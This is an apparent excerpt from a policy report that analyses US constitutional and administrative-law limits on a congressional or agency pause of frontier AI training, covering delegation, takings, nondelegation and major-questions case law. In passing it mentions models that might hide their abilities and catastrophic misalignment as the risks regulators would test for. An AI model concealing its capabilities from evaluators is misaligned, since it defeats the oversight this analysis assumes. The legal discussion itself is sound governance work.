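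Congress could use a similar procedure for AI, within the constitutional limits on delegation. It would vote explicitly for a pause and ask a commission to propose and justify the computing threshold and the conditions for resuming. The package would take effect unless Congress rejected it. Members could still blame the commission for the details, but they could not deny having voted for a pause.

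The comparison is limited because the commission could inspect each base and estimate how much money closing it would save, whereas nobody can yet measure the risk from a frontier model nearly as well. The final vote was also a weaker check than it sounds, because a list took effect unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting it, and a president who had accepted the list could veto that resolution. A stronger design would require Congress to vote for the package. About 12% of the laws in Epstein and O'Halloran's sample required congressional approval before an agency's decision could take effect, and half put a time limit on the powers they delegated.

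### Does delegation let legislators escape responsibility?

The legal scholar David Schoenbrod considers delegation a serious harm to democracy. In *Delegation and Democracy* (1999), he argues that the Constitution makes members of Congress vote on new laws so that voters know whom to blame. One-fifth of the members present can force a recorded vote. When Congress delegates, members can claim credit for the law's goals while leaving the agency to take the blame for its costs. They can also privately help constituents on both sides of a dispute with the agency, since nobody publicly records that work.

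Schoenbrod's main example is the Clean Air Act of 1970, which passed almost unanimously. It left most limits on pollution to the Environmental Protection Agency, but one section required carmakers to cut three pollutants by 90%. Members of Congress seriously fought over that section and few others, because it specified exactly what carmakers had to do. Delegation can also produce too little regulation. Schoenbrod believes that Congress would have acted against leaded gasoline years earlier if it had been unable to leave the problem to the agency.

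An open pause would create the kind of fight Schoenbrod wants. If a bill bans training runs above 10^25 operations, a member can propose raising the limit to 10^26, and the other members have to vote on it. A bill that requires models to be "safe" has no such number to fight over. Even a 200-page statute on the format of a safety case could leave the acceptable level of risk to an agency.

Jerry Mashaw, another legal scholar, has defended delegation since *Prodelegation: Why Administrators Should Make Political Decisions* (1985). In a later passage that Schoenbrod quotes, Mashaw doubts that votes on specific wording tell voters much, because no member controls the whole text of a bill and voters mostly need to know whether a candidate is, say, pro-labour or pro-business. He adds that voters who dislike delegation can vote against members who delegate. Schoenbrod replies that voters rarely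 get to choose a candidate who would not delegate.

Detailed laws have problems too, since the industries they affect may help write the details. Epstein and O'Halloran quote the legal scholars Daniel Farber and Philip Frickey, who observe that the Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930 was full of exact numbers and that Congress largely let the affected industries work them out. AI companies could likewise help set a pause's computing threshold, and few voters would understand who gained from a threshold of 10^26 instead of 10^25.

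Mashaw also argues that a president can make agencies respond to voters. A new president can replace the head of a licensing agency and change its policy, while a detailed statute stays in force until Congress amends it. Schoenbrod answers that voters choose a president on many issues at once, that the president need not sign an agency's rules, and that responding to voters is different from taking responsibility for a decision. An AI halt may be an exception, because if the most valuable companies in the country had to stop their main work, journalists would ask the president about it every week.

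Ordinary Americans don't seem to share the faith in presidential control of agencies. Feinstein (2024), in *Presidential Administration and the Accountability Illusion*, gave nearly 5,400 people one of fifteen descriptions of an agency facing a decision and asked how accountable the agency was "to people like you". People did not rate the agency as more accountable when the president could appoint its leaders, fire them at will or review its rules. Insulating it from the president did not raise the ratings either. The study measured perceptions, and people may underestimate how much influence their votes have. But the results make it hard to claim that presidential control reassures people that agencies answer to them.

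The better argument for agencies is that they have to explain themselves. Congress can legislate without giving reasons or evidence, as Legal Planet's *The Misleading Argument Against Delegation* (2016) points out, while an agency usually has to defend its rules in public and in court. Mashaw's *Reasoned Administration* (2007) treats giving reasons as a basis of democratic government. Staszewski's *Reason-Giving and Accountability* (2009) proposes it as an alternative to relying on elections to hold officials accountable.

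Congress could pass a two-page law pausing AI development without explaining why, whereas a licensing agency might publish 300 pages on why it chose its risk threshold, so citizens would learn more from the agency. But once the rule was final, the agency would explain only why each application had failed, and no official would have to explain why the country should halt AI. The agency could fix this by stating in the draft rule that it expected to refuse every developer, and inviting comments on that. Mashaw's argument also does not justify decisions that skip the normal procedure, such as Commerce's June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

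Schoenbrod is more convincing on who should decide to stop an entire industry, because that is a choice of goals and every voter has a stake in it. Mashaw's argument is stronger for the later details, such as which tests show that a model can hide its abilities. An open pause with delegated rules for resuming would give each decision to the institution better suited to it, provided that Congress said how much risk it would accept.

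### Should company leaders set the pace?

A government can move the decision even further from voters by letting AI companies make it, because voters cannot remove a chief executive who sets the wrong pace for AI development. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common rules for AI companies in democratic countries, and coordination with China. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects that the plan would benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revise the plan whenever it got in the company's way.

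Karpf is especially sceptical of the evaluators. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them. Evaluators who earn far less than the engineers they sit beside may hope the company will hire them, and if investors in AI pay them well, they are hardly independent. Karpf compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at Enron.

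This seems too pessimistic about evaluators' willingness to criticise. METR's October review sharply criticised Anthropic's risk report, and Anthropic let METR publish the review. But METR needed Anthropic's permission to publish and had no power to stop a model, which supports Karpf's view that evaluators need legal authority. The charge of self-regulation is also only partly fair to Amodei, who wants mandatory evaluation and has said the government should be able to block dangerous models.

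Praising a company's own plan may be the easiest way for legislators to avoid blame, since they don't have to vote on anything. A licensing law would at least give a public official the final decision, though the companies would still write the safety cases and produce most of the evidence. A pause defined by computing power would depend much less on the companies' judgement, because officials could check the size of a training run without deciding whether the model was safe.

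## Constitutional limits on Congress: pausing AI directly or delegating the decision

Schoenbrod and Mashaw disagree about whether Congress should leave hard choices to agencies. The Constitution, as the Supreme Court now reads it, nearly always allows Congress to do so. An open pause mostly avoids the question of delegation because Congress makes the main decision itself, but developers could still challenge the pause on free speech grounds or demand compensation.

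### Can Congress ban training at all?

Congress can legislate only on subjects that the Constitution lists, and the relevant one here is commerce among the states. The Supreme Court has read that power broadly since *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), which upheld a federal penalty on a farmer for growing extra wheat to use on his farm. The power has limits, as Eskridge and Rao explain in *Article I, Section 1*. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Court struck down a federal ban on having a gun near a school, which it did not consider a regulation of economic activity.

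Training a frontier model is much closer to growing wheat, the activity in Wickard v. Filburn, than to possessing a gun near a school, the activity in United States v. Lopez. A developer buys chips that cross borders, spends tens or hundreds of millions of dollars and sells the result nationwide. A company that trained a model purely for its own use would be in roughly the position of Filburn, who lost his challenge to federal limits on wheat he grew for his own farm.

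### Is a model speech?

Free speech is a better argument for developers, because courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech. In the 1990s, federal law required Daniel Bernstein to get a licence to export Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. He argued that the requirement prevented academics from publishing and teaching their work, and a district court agreed. Mark and Scher (2025) note in *Governing AI R&D* that the appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, which gives instructions to a machine instead of communicating with people. The case also left no binding precedent.

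Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. The amendment probably also protects what people write with a model's help, though the model has no speech rights of its own. If they are right, a ban on new training is easier to defend than an order to shut down a model already in use, because only the shutdown takes away a tool people already write with.

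A licensing system raises the problem of prior restraint, or stopping speech before it happens. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow licences for releasing models, because a proper licensing procedure gives developers enough protection. That defence would be weaker if an agency left applications unanswered. Mark and Scher are less optimistic about classifying AI research as secret, because the government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A pause is therefore legally safer if it stops training runs and leaves scientific papers alone.

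These are predictions by two people who want the law to constrain dangerous AI, and courts could well disagree about how to distinguish an algorithm from a model's weights. But a limit of 10^25 operations applies regardless of the finished model's output, so it would be hard to portray as censorship.

### What the Lake Tahoe moratorium means for a pause

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay for private property it takes for public use. Courts also apply this rule to some regulations that let owners keep their property but not use it. The closest precedent for a pause is the Supreme Court's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002).

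Lake Tahoe, on the California-Nevada border, was losing its clarity because runoff from new roads and houses fed algae. A regional agency stopped nearly all building on the most sensitive land from August 1981 to April 1984 while it wrote a development plan. About 400 owners of vacant lots and other plaintiffs sued, arguing that a ban on all economic use of land always requires compensation, even when the ban is short.

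The Tahoe landowners lost 6–3. Ten years earlier, in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council*, the Court had sided with an owner who paid $975,000 for two lots that a building ban then made worthless. The *Tahoe-Sierra* majority limited that decision to permanent losses of all value, reasoning that land under a temporary ban regains its value when the ban ends. A 32-month moratorium is therefore not automatically a taking. Courts must consider the circumstances, including how long the ban lasts and what owners reasonably expected when they invested. Tahoe owners waited an average of 25 years between buying a lot and building a house.

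AI developers could argue that their losses are worse. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on chips with a useful life of five years, intending to use them immediately. A 32-month pause would use up more than half of that life, and the company could not get it back. However, it could still use the chips to run existing models or rent them to other businesses, so the pause would hardly make them worthless. In *Tahoe-Sierra* the Court cited an earlier case in which a ban on selling eagle feathers was not a taking because it did not bar other uses. The Court also acknowledged that a safety regulation might not be a taking even if it denied an owner all use of the property.

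An indefinite pause is more vulnerable. The Court wrote that a moratorium of more than a year may deserve "special skepticism", but accepted this one because the agency reasonably needed the time to plan. It did not decide what happens when officials keep extending a temporary ban. In dissent, Chief Justice William Rehnquist pointed out that the owners had been unable to build for almost six years, counting a later court injunction. The "permanent" ban in *Lucas* had lasted less than two. The owner of a half-built data center could make the same argument against the moratorium in S. 4214, which has no end date. A pause until January 1, 2029, would be easier to defend, especially if Congress explained what it would do with the time.

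Winning a takings case would not normally let developers resume training, because the usual remedy is money. A large award might still persuade Congress to repeal the pause. Developers could challenge an open pause as soon as it took effect. A halting standard would probably delay their claims, possibly by years, because owners generally have to apply for permission and get a final answer before they can claim that a regulation goes too far.

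### The intelligible principle

If Congress leaves the decision to an agency, developers can also argue that it has given away its power to make law. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must give officials an "intelligible principle" to follow. The phrase comes from *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), a tariff case that the Supreme Court discussed again in *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025). Congress had set a tariff of four cents a pound on barium dioxide. The president could raise or lower it by up to 50% to equalise American and foreign production costs, but only after finding certain facts about those costs.

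The Court has struck down only two statutes under this doctrine, both in 1935. In *Panama Refining*, the president could ban the transport of certain petroleum products, but Congress had given no criterion for when to do so. In *Schechter Poultry*, the president could approve "codes of fair competition" for industries across the country, with little more guidance than the general aim of reviving the economy. Since then the Court has accepted very loose instructions, such as to regulate in the "public interest" or set "just and reasonable" rates. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the 2025 case *FCC v. Consumers' Research* calls the doctrine "remarkably lax".

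### The Benzene case and the meaning of "safe"

The most important precedent for a halting standard is a 1980 case about benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wanted to cut the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had no direct evidence that 10 parts per million caused leukemia. Its policy was to presume that no amount of a carcinogen was safe unless industry proved otherwise, which OSHA believed nobody could do. It would then set the lowest limit that companies could meet without ruin.

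This was close to affirmative safety, except that the agency had adopted it without clear instructions from Congress. It was also milder than a halting standard for AI, because companies that met the new limit could keep using benzene.

The Supreme Court rejected the rule 5–4, without a majority opinion. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for a plurality that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. OSHA therefore first had to show that benzene posed a significant risk at the existing limit. Stevens considered a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly not significant, but wrote that a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling gasoline vapour might well be.

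The plurality chose this reading partly to limit OSHA's power. Industry used thousands of known or suspected carcinogens, so OSHA's reading would have let the agency impose enormous costs for little or no benefit. Stevens would not assume that Congress had intended this "unprecedented power over American industry" without a clear mandate. He added that the statute might be unconstitutional under the 1935 cases if it set no limit. Rehnquist thought part of the statute was unconstitutional because Congress had not indicated how safe a workplace had to be when perfect safety was out of reach.

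If Congress let an agency set "safe" standards for frontier AI and the agency refused every developer that could not prove zero risk, developers would probably win a court challenge under the plurality's approach. The agency's case would be much stronger if it instead found a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance that a model would kill thousands of people. Stevens did not require scientific certainty or an exact probability, and he allowed agencies to make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

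Congress could avoid this dispute by writing into the statute that AI developers must prove safety. The plurality put the burden of proof on OSHA because Congress had not moved it to industry, as it had for some other toxic substances. Stevens also agreed that OSHA's reading would have been proper if the purpose of the act had been to eliminate all risk of serious harm. A court following the plurality could therefore uphold an explicit zero-risk rule but refuse to read one into the word "safe".

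### From air pollution to phone bills

In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), trucking companies and other opponents of tighter air pollution limits argued that the Clean Air Act delegated too much power to the Environmental Protection Agency. The act told the agency to set air-quality standards at levels "requisite to protect the public health", without stating how much risk was acceptable. The Court upheld the act, reading "requisite" to mean neither more nor less strict than necessary. It also held that an agency cannot fix an unconstitutionally broad delegation by adopting limits of its own. If Congress gave a new AI department no guidance, the department could not make the statute constitutional by writing careful rules.

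*Gundy v. United States* (2019) looked like the start of a change. A 2006 law let the attorney general decide how its registration rules applied to about 500,000 people convicted of sex offences before it passed. The Court upheld the law 5–3, with Justice Brett Kavanaugh not participating. Justice Elena Kagan's plurality opinion read the law narrowly, as requiring the attorney general to apply the rules to all of them as soon as feasible. According to SCOTUSblog, Kagan accepted that completely unguided power would have raised a constitutional question.

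Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas. Gorsuch would require Congress to make policy choices itself, leaving officials to fill in details or find the facts that trigger a rule. Justice Samuel Alito voted to uphold the law but wrote that he would support reconsidering the doctrine, as Reason reported. Later that year, Kavanaugh wrote in another case that Gorsuch's analysis might deserve further consideration, and traced it to Rehnquist's opinion in the benzene case. That made five justices who seemed open to a stricter test.

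They had an opportunity in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. Phone companies must pay a share of their revenue into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, people with low incomes, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the share, which rose from less than 4% in 1998 to nearly 37% in 2025, and customers usually pay it through their phone bills. The statute sets no maximum and requires only that the money be "sufficient" for the programmes. The nonprofit Consumers' Research and others sued, and an appeals court ruled the arrangement unconstitutional.

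The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 6–3 on June 27, 2025, in a majority opinion by Kagan that Roberts and Kavanaugh joined. The Supreme Court (2025) asked whether Congress had made clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the boundaries of its power. Kagan found one boundary in the word "sufficient", which she read as setting both a minimum and a maximum. A friend asked to order sufficient food for five people who comes back with 500 pizzas has not followed instructions. Another boundary was that the FCC could subsidise only services that were essential, widely used and affordable.

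Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Alito, thought the majority had rewritten the statute, because Congress had only told the FCC to "consider" most of those criteria. The dissent claimed to apply the existing test but did so much more strictly. Gorsuch argued that officials can have wide discretion to design a tax stamp but need far more detailed instructions to regulate an entire industry. In his view, Congress itself had to set a tax's rate or at least cap it.

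Kagan considered requiring a cap pointless, since Congress could comply by setting an absurd one of $5 trillion. Gorsuch replied that even an absurd cap would force every member to explain a vote for it. This is essentially Schoenbrod's argument about accountability, and it favours a pause with a numerical threshold over a law that merely requires AI to be "safe". Eskridge, a Yale law professor, is more worried that a strict doctrine could unsettle decades of agency rules. Rao, a federal appeals judge, thinks open-ended delegation lets Congress avoid responsibility for hard choices.

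Kavanaugh's separate opinion would give Congress more room to delegate on national security. That could help an AI law aimed at cyberweapons or foreign rivals, but it would less clearly help one that licenses ordinary commercial training in Texas. (The tariff dispute in *Learning Resources* was mainly about whether Congress had granted a power at all.) Kavanaugh was much more critical of delegation to independent agencies, whose leaders the president cannot freely dismiss, and suggested that such agencies might have to get Congress's approval for their rules. A cabinet department like the one Sanders and Casar propose would avoid that objection.

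### Three ways to write the same power

If Congress wants to let a cabinet secretary stop frontier training, it could write the law's central sentence in any of these ways.

| Wording | Current law | Gorsuch's stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| "The Secretary may prohibit the training of AI models whenever the Secretary considers it appropriate." | Probably invalid | Invalid |
| "No one may train a frontier AI model without a licence, which the Secretary shall grant only if the applicant shows that the model will be safe." | Probably valid | Probably invalid |
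| "Before January 1, 2029, no one may train an AI model with more than 10^26 operations unless the Secretary finds that its yearly chance of killing 1,000 people is below one in a million." | Valid | Probably valid |

A power to act when "appropriate" has the same defect as the petroleum statute in *Panama Refining*, because Congress does not say why the secretary should act. A court would first look for limits elsewhere in the law. If a preamble described catastrophic accidents, for example, judges might read "appropriate" to mean appropriate for preventing them. That could be enough for the Supreme Court's current majority, but read alone, the provision gives an official complete control over an industry.

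The licensing sentence is much less vulnerable to challenge under current law. "Safe" is about as definite as "requisite to protect the public health", and the EPA's air standards also affected the whole economy. The sentence expressly puts the burden on the applicant, which addresses one of the plurality's objections in the benzene case. Congress should define "frontier", because otherwise the secretary could decide whom the law covers.

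Gorsuch would probably still reject it, because the secretary would choose how much risk the country accepts. Some vague phrases acquire a meaning through long use, as "just and reasonable" has in setting utility prices. "Safe" has no comparable history for frontier AI, so a secretary could interpret it to allow a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe or only a one-in-a-billion chance.

In the sentence with numbers, Congress chooses the computing threshold, the end date and the acceptable risk. The secretary only has to find a fact, much as the president did when adjusting the tariff on barium dioxide. Officials could estimate production costs for the tariff, but nobody can yet reliably measure a model's yearly chance of killing 1,000 people. A sceptical judge might therefore conclude that the secretary was making policy rather than finding a fact. If the court struck out only the exception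 that depends on the secretary's finding, training above the threshold would stay illegal until 2029.

The standard in this last sentence would also halt development, since no developer could currently prove such a low risk. That does not make the delegation invalid, because the nondelegation doctrine concerns how much guidance officials have. Whether anyone can comply is a separate question, which courts address partly through feasibility review. A precise standard that no company meets can therefore be more secure under this doctrine than a vague, achievable one.

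### How far the doctrine favours an open pause

A pause with a fixed threshold and a fixed end date delegates almost nothing, so it would satisfy either test. The Sanders-Casar pause is less secure because it ends when the new department is fully staffed and has clear rules. Current law very probably allows this, since Congress has stated what must happen first. But the barium tariff depended on production costs that the president did not control, whereas a secretary could prolong the AI pause by hiring slowly or delaying the rules. Gorsuch might see that as a policy choice. Congress could largely remove the problem by setting a final date on which the pause ends even if those conditions are unmet.

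For now, the doctrine gives Congress only a weak reason to prefer an open pause. Only three justices supported the stricter approach in 2025, and most versions of a licensing law would survive the majority's test. But Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, notes that all three main opinions stressed that larger powers require more guidance, a principle that lower courts might develop further. The power to stop an entire industry would be a natural case for doing so.

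The bigger risk to a halting standard is that a court upholds the statute but narrows it, as the justices did in the benzene case, in *Gundy*, and, at least according to Gorsuch, in the phone-bill case. The senator who lacks the votes for a pause is relying on the word "safe" to produce one. If judges decide that "safe" means free of significant risk, the agency may have to grant licences that the senator expected it to refuse. The senator could prevent this by explicitly requiring developers to eliminate all risk, but then everyone in Congress would know that they were voting for a halt.

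## The major questions doctrine and an agency halt

Even if Congress may delegate the power to stop frontier AI, a court can rule that it never did. Under the major questions doctrine, judges first ask whether an agency is claiming a power of vast economic or political significance. If it is, they ask whether Congress clearly granted that power. Wording that would be broad enough in an ordinary case may not meet that standard.

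A halt would very probably count as a major question. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023) lists Justice Neil Gorsuch's criteria, which include great political significance, an effect on a significant portion of the economy, and billions of dollars in private spending. Stopping frontier training would easily meet the first two, so the argument in court would mostly be about whether Congress clearly gave the agency that power.

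### Why the FDA lost its case on cigarettes

The closest parallel to a halting standard is a case about tobacco. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had always said it had no power over cigarettes, decided that nicotine was a drug and that cigarettes were devices for delivering it. The FDA prohibited sales to anyone under 18, made shops check the identification of customers under 27, and restricted advertising, but it did not ban cigarettes. Tobacco companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4.

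In *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for the majority that Congress could not have meant the FDA's statute to cover cigarettes. The statute generally allows a drug or device on the market only with reasonable assurance that it is safe. The agency had just documented that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year, and no instructions on the packet could make smoking safe. If the statute covered cigarettes, the FDA would therefore have to take them off the market, but Congress had passed several laws about tobacco that left it on sale.

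The FDA had tried to avoid this result by calling cigarettes "safe" in the sense that banning them would harm public health more than leaving them on sale. The Supreme Court held that the FDA had to weigh the product's own risks against its therapeutic benefits, and that there was "no room for tobacco products" in the statutory scheme. CancerNetwork reported that Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with three others, denied that the statute would have required a ban.

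If an agency with general power over product safety announced that nobody can show a frontier model to be safe, an AI developer could copy the tobacco companies' argument. It could argue that the agency would have to refuse every model, that Congress cannot have meant a general safety law to close the industry, and that the law therefore doesn't cover frontier models, an argument that gets stronger as the agency's evidence of danger improves.

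The agency could also lose much more than the halt. The FDA lost its rules on selling cigarettes to children and had no authority over tobacco until Congress explicitly granted it in 2009, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson*.

The parallel is imperfect because O'Connor could point to 35 years of tobacco legislation, and a developer would need similar evidence that Congress wanted frontier AI to continue. But O'Connor also wrote that judges should use "common sense" about how Congress would delegate a decision of such "economic and political magnitude", and that reasoning applies well beyond tobacco.

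### Evictions, vaccines, coal and student loans

Between 2021 and 2023 the Supreme Court rejected four large claims of agency power, which Chief Justice John Roberts later summarised in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026).

| Case | What the statute allowed | What the agency claimed | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction moratorium (2021) | Rules "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease | A national limit on evictions | Nearly $50 billion |
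| Workplace vaccination (2022) | Rules for "safe and healthful working conditions" | A vaccine mandate | 84 million people |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | The "best system of emission reduction" | A national shift away from coal power | Billions of dollars in compliance costs |
| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | Power to "waive or modify" student-aid rules in an emergency | Cancellation of student loans | $430 billion |

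The government lost the eviction case partly because a public health agency was regulating landlords, even though the justices did not question that a moratorium was necessary to prevent the spread of COVID-19. An AI agency could likewise convince a court that a halt would prevent a catastrophe and still lose because Congress had given it a different job.

The agency's history mattered in the vaccination case because OSHA, the workplace safety agency, had never adopted a broad public health rule of this kind in half a century. In another 2022 case, *Biden v. Missouri*, the Court upheld a vaccine requirement for millions of healthcare workers, although that statute did not mention vaccines either. States commonly required vaccines for these workers, and the federal government regularly made them take other precautions. A general safety power can therefore support a very large measure if the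 industry is already subject to similar ones, but a new AI department would have no such history.

*West Virginia v. EPA* gave the doctrine its name. Of these four cases, it also involves the rule most like a halting standard. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set emission limits that would have made power companies shift to other sources of electricity, but it did not order coal plants to close. The Court accepted that an agency's reading of a statute might succeed in an ordinary case and still fail in a major one.

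The Court also counted it against the EPA that Congress had "conspicuously and repeatedly declined" to pass such a programme. If Congress votes down an open pause on AI several times and an agency then halts development under a general safety law, developers will cite those votes against it in court.

In *Biden v. Nebraska*, the government argued that emergency statutes exist to give officials discretion when something unforeseen happens. A majority disagreed and applied the doctrine. An official who stopped AI development after a serious accident would still need to show that Congress had clearly granted that power.

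Even when a question is not major, agencies now have a harder time defending their reading of a statute in court. For 40 years, the *Chevron* doctrine required judges to accept any permissible agency reading of an unclear statute. The Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. Congress can still expressly leave some choices to the agency. If an AI department decided that "safe" meant "misalignment confidently ruled out", a court would not have to defer to it.

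### The 2026 tariff ruling

In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits, then put tariffs on goods from nearly every country. At one point the total rate on most Chinese goods was 145%. Trump relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property during an emergency. By the time the Supreme Court ruled, the government had collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*.

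On February 20, 2026, the Court held 6–3 that the act does not authorize tariffs. All six justices in the majority read the act this way because tariffs are taxes and the government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that only this part of the reasoning is binding precedent.

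Roberts added a section on the major questions doctrine, which only Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined. He noted that Congress normally delegates tariff power explicitly and limits the size and duration of the tariffs, and that no president had used this act to impose tariffs in its half century. The stakes were also far larger than in earlier cases. The government itself put the deficit reduction at $4 trillion and said international agreements could be worth $15 trillion.

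Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the doctrine unnecessary because an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to defeat the tariffs. IEEPA's main provision combines nine verbs with 11 objects, which makes 99 possible powers, and Kagan pointed out that none of the 98 not in dispute raises revenue.

Gorsuch and Barrett, who both joined Roberts in full, disagree about what the doctrine is. Gorsuch sees it as a firm rule that protects Congress's lawmaking power by denying officials extraordinary power without a clear statement from Congress. He traces the rule to old cases about companies, agents and towns, one of which is very close to a halting standard.

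The charter of Cahaba, Alabama, let the town license liquor sellers. The town charged $1,000 for a licence, fined James Burnett for not having one, and imprisoned him when he did not pay. In *Ex parte Burnett* (1857), an Alabama court reasoned that such a high fee effectively banned liquor sales, and that the town could not impose a ban without an express grant of that power. An AI developer could similarly argue that Congress created an office to license models, and that refusing every model amounts to prohibiting them. The state ruling would not bind a federal court, but Gorsuch has used it to explain the federal doctrine.

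Barrett sees the doctrine as ordinary reading in context. In *Biden v. Nebraska*, she imagined a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the kids have fun. A two-day trip to an amusement park would be fun, but the parent probably did not authorize it. Other context could change that answer, so in her view Congress need not always spell out a major power. Gorsuch replies that the example works only because people already expect a babysitter to get clear permission for anything extraordinary, which is the same rule he applies to agencies.

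Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented with Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, but remains a "strong proponent" of the doctrine. He considered the authorization clear, noting that President Nixon had imposed a 10% tariff in 1971 and that an appeals court upheld it under an earlier law with the same wording. Kavanaugh also found it odd that a president could ban all imports from China but not charge a $1 tariff on them.

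In Kavanaugh's view, Congress does not have to use "magic words" because courts look at four clues: whether officials are finding a new power in an old statute, how they read it before, whether the action fits the agency's expertise, and whether the agency relies on an obscure provision.

### How the justices might vote on an AI halt

The tariff ruling makes the doctrine look weaker, since only three justices applied it. Ronald Levin, a law professor, argues in The Regulatory Review that the doctrine may matter less than it once seemed to, partly because Justice Barrett's support now appears "nominal at best".

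This probably overstates the agency's chances of imposing a domestic halt on AI training. The three dissenters still accept the doctrine for domestic matters. With Roberts and Gorsuch they make five, and Barrett would also expect Congress to make such a large decision itself. Kagan's group might read a broad safety law more generously, as they did in the coal and student-loan cases, but on this count they would be outvoted.

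Declaring an emergency would not help the agency much. The majority in *Biden v. Nebraska* refused to make an exception for emergencies, and Roberts repeated the point in 2026, quoting an earlier justice's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". The first emergency under IEEPA, declared over the Iranian hostage crisis, is still in force more than four decades later. An AI emergency could easily last as long if it ended only when someone proved that advanced models were safe.

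The doctrine would probably be a weaker obstacle to an order under a national security statute. Kavanaugh's group would not apply it to foreign affairs statutes, and Kagan's group would not demand special clarity under any statute. If the justices voted as they did in February, at most three would apply the doctrine to such an order, probably including the June 2026 directive to Anthropic. Even those three might apply a weaker version. Roberts left open how the doctrine works for foreign affairs powers other than tariffs, and Gorsuch would relax it where the president has independent constitutional authority, such as command of the armed forces. The government could still lose on the ordinary meaning of the statute, as it did over tariffs.

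A president who wants to halt AI therefore has a reason to call it a matter of foreign affairs. IEEPA also allows a president to "prohibit" the "use" of property in which any foreign national has an interest. A large AI company probably has some foreign investors, so a president could claim the power to stop its training runs. The Court did not decide how far the act's non-tariff powers extend. But the emergency must concern a threat that comes at least substantially from outside the United States, which would be hard to show if the feared system were an American model in a Texas data center.

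Gorsuch worries that an exception for foreign affairs would have no clear boundary. Climate change and the pandemic affected other countries, yet the Court applied the doctrine in cases about both. The exception would be hard to limit for AI too, since almost any argument for stopping it involves foreign rivals or a danger to the whole world.

### The same halt under three statutes

If an agency barred every company from training a frontier model until it could confidently rule out misalignment, training would stop, because no company can do that. Whether the halt survived in court would depend heavily on the statute the agency relied on.

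An old general statute would be the weakest basis. OSHA, for example, might prohibit employees from working on frontier training runs because a catastrophic model would kill them along with everyone else. Although human extinction is certainly incompatible with "safe and healthful working conditions", OSHA has never claimed such a power, the danger is not specific to workplaces, and nobody who voted for the statute in 1970 was thinking about AI. Kavanaugh could not call the provision obscure, since it is central to OSHA's work, but the other three clues count against the agency. OSHA lost the vaccination case even though it had a much better argument there, since people do catch diseases at work.

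A new statute that requires "reasonable" safety is a closer case. Suppose Congress creates an AI department and tells it to license any frontier model whose developer gives "reasonable assurance of safety", a standard much like the FDA's for medical devices. The department can clearly refuse a particular model, because Congress created it for that purpose, but its authority to refuse every model for ten years is much less clear.

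The department would argue that Congress never promised anyone a licence, and that the department must refuse an application when the evidence is missing. The developers would cite *Ex parte Burnett* and the tobacco case. They would add that Congress must have expected the department to approve some applications, because it set application fees and review deadlines.

Judges might also look at what members of Congress said before the vote. Jackson would consult committee reports, though several of the other justices distrust them. The senator who wanted a secret halt helped pass the bill by falsely promising colleagues that careful companies would get their licences. If a committee report included that promise, developers could cite it against the halt as evidence that Congress never meant to stop the industry.

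Under such a statute, the doctrine also gives the department a reason to be less open. The department would look like an ordinary licensing office if it rejected applications one at a time, each for gaps in that company's evidence. Announcing that no company can currently qualify would be more honest, but the department's lawyers would probably advise against it because it would give developers their best argument under the doctrine.

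Congress can remove most of these problems by adding one more clause: "The Secretary shall refuse approval unless the applicant meets this standard, even if no developer can meet it." A court would still consider the halt a major question, but Congress would have answered it in the text, so every group of justices should reach the same result. The clause should satisfy Gorsuch because it is a clear statement, Barrett because the halt would be the most natural reading, Kagan because the words alone would be enough, and Kavanaugh because the power would be neither new nor obscure.

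The clause also distinguishes an agency halt from both of the developers' precedents. In *Ex parte Burnett*, the town lacked an express power to prohibit sales, whereas this secretary would have one. The tobacco companies won by arguing that Congress could not have intended the ban that its safety law would require. A developer can't make that argument when Congress has explicitly accepted the possibility of a ban.

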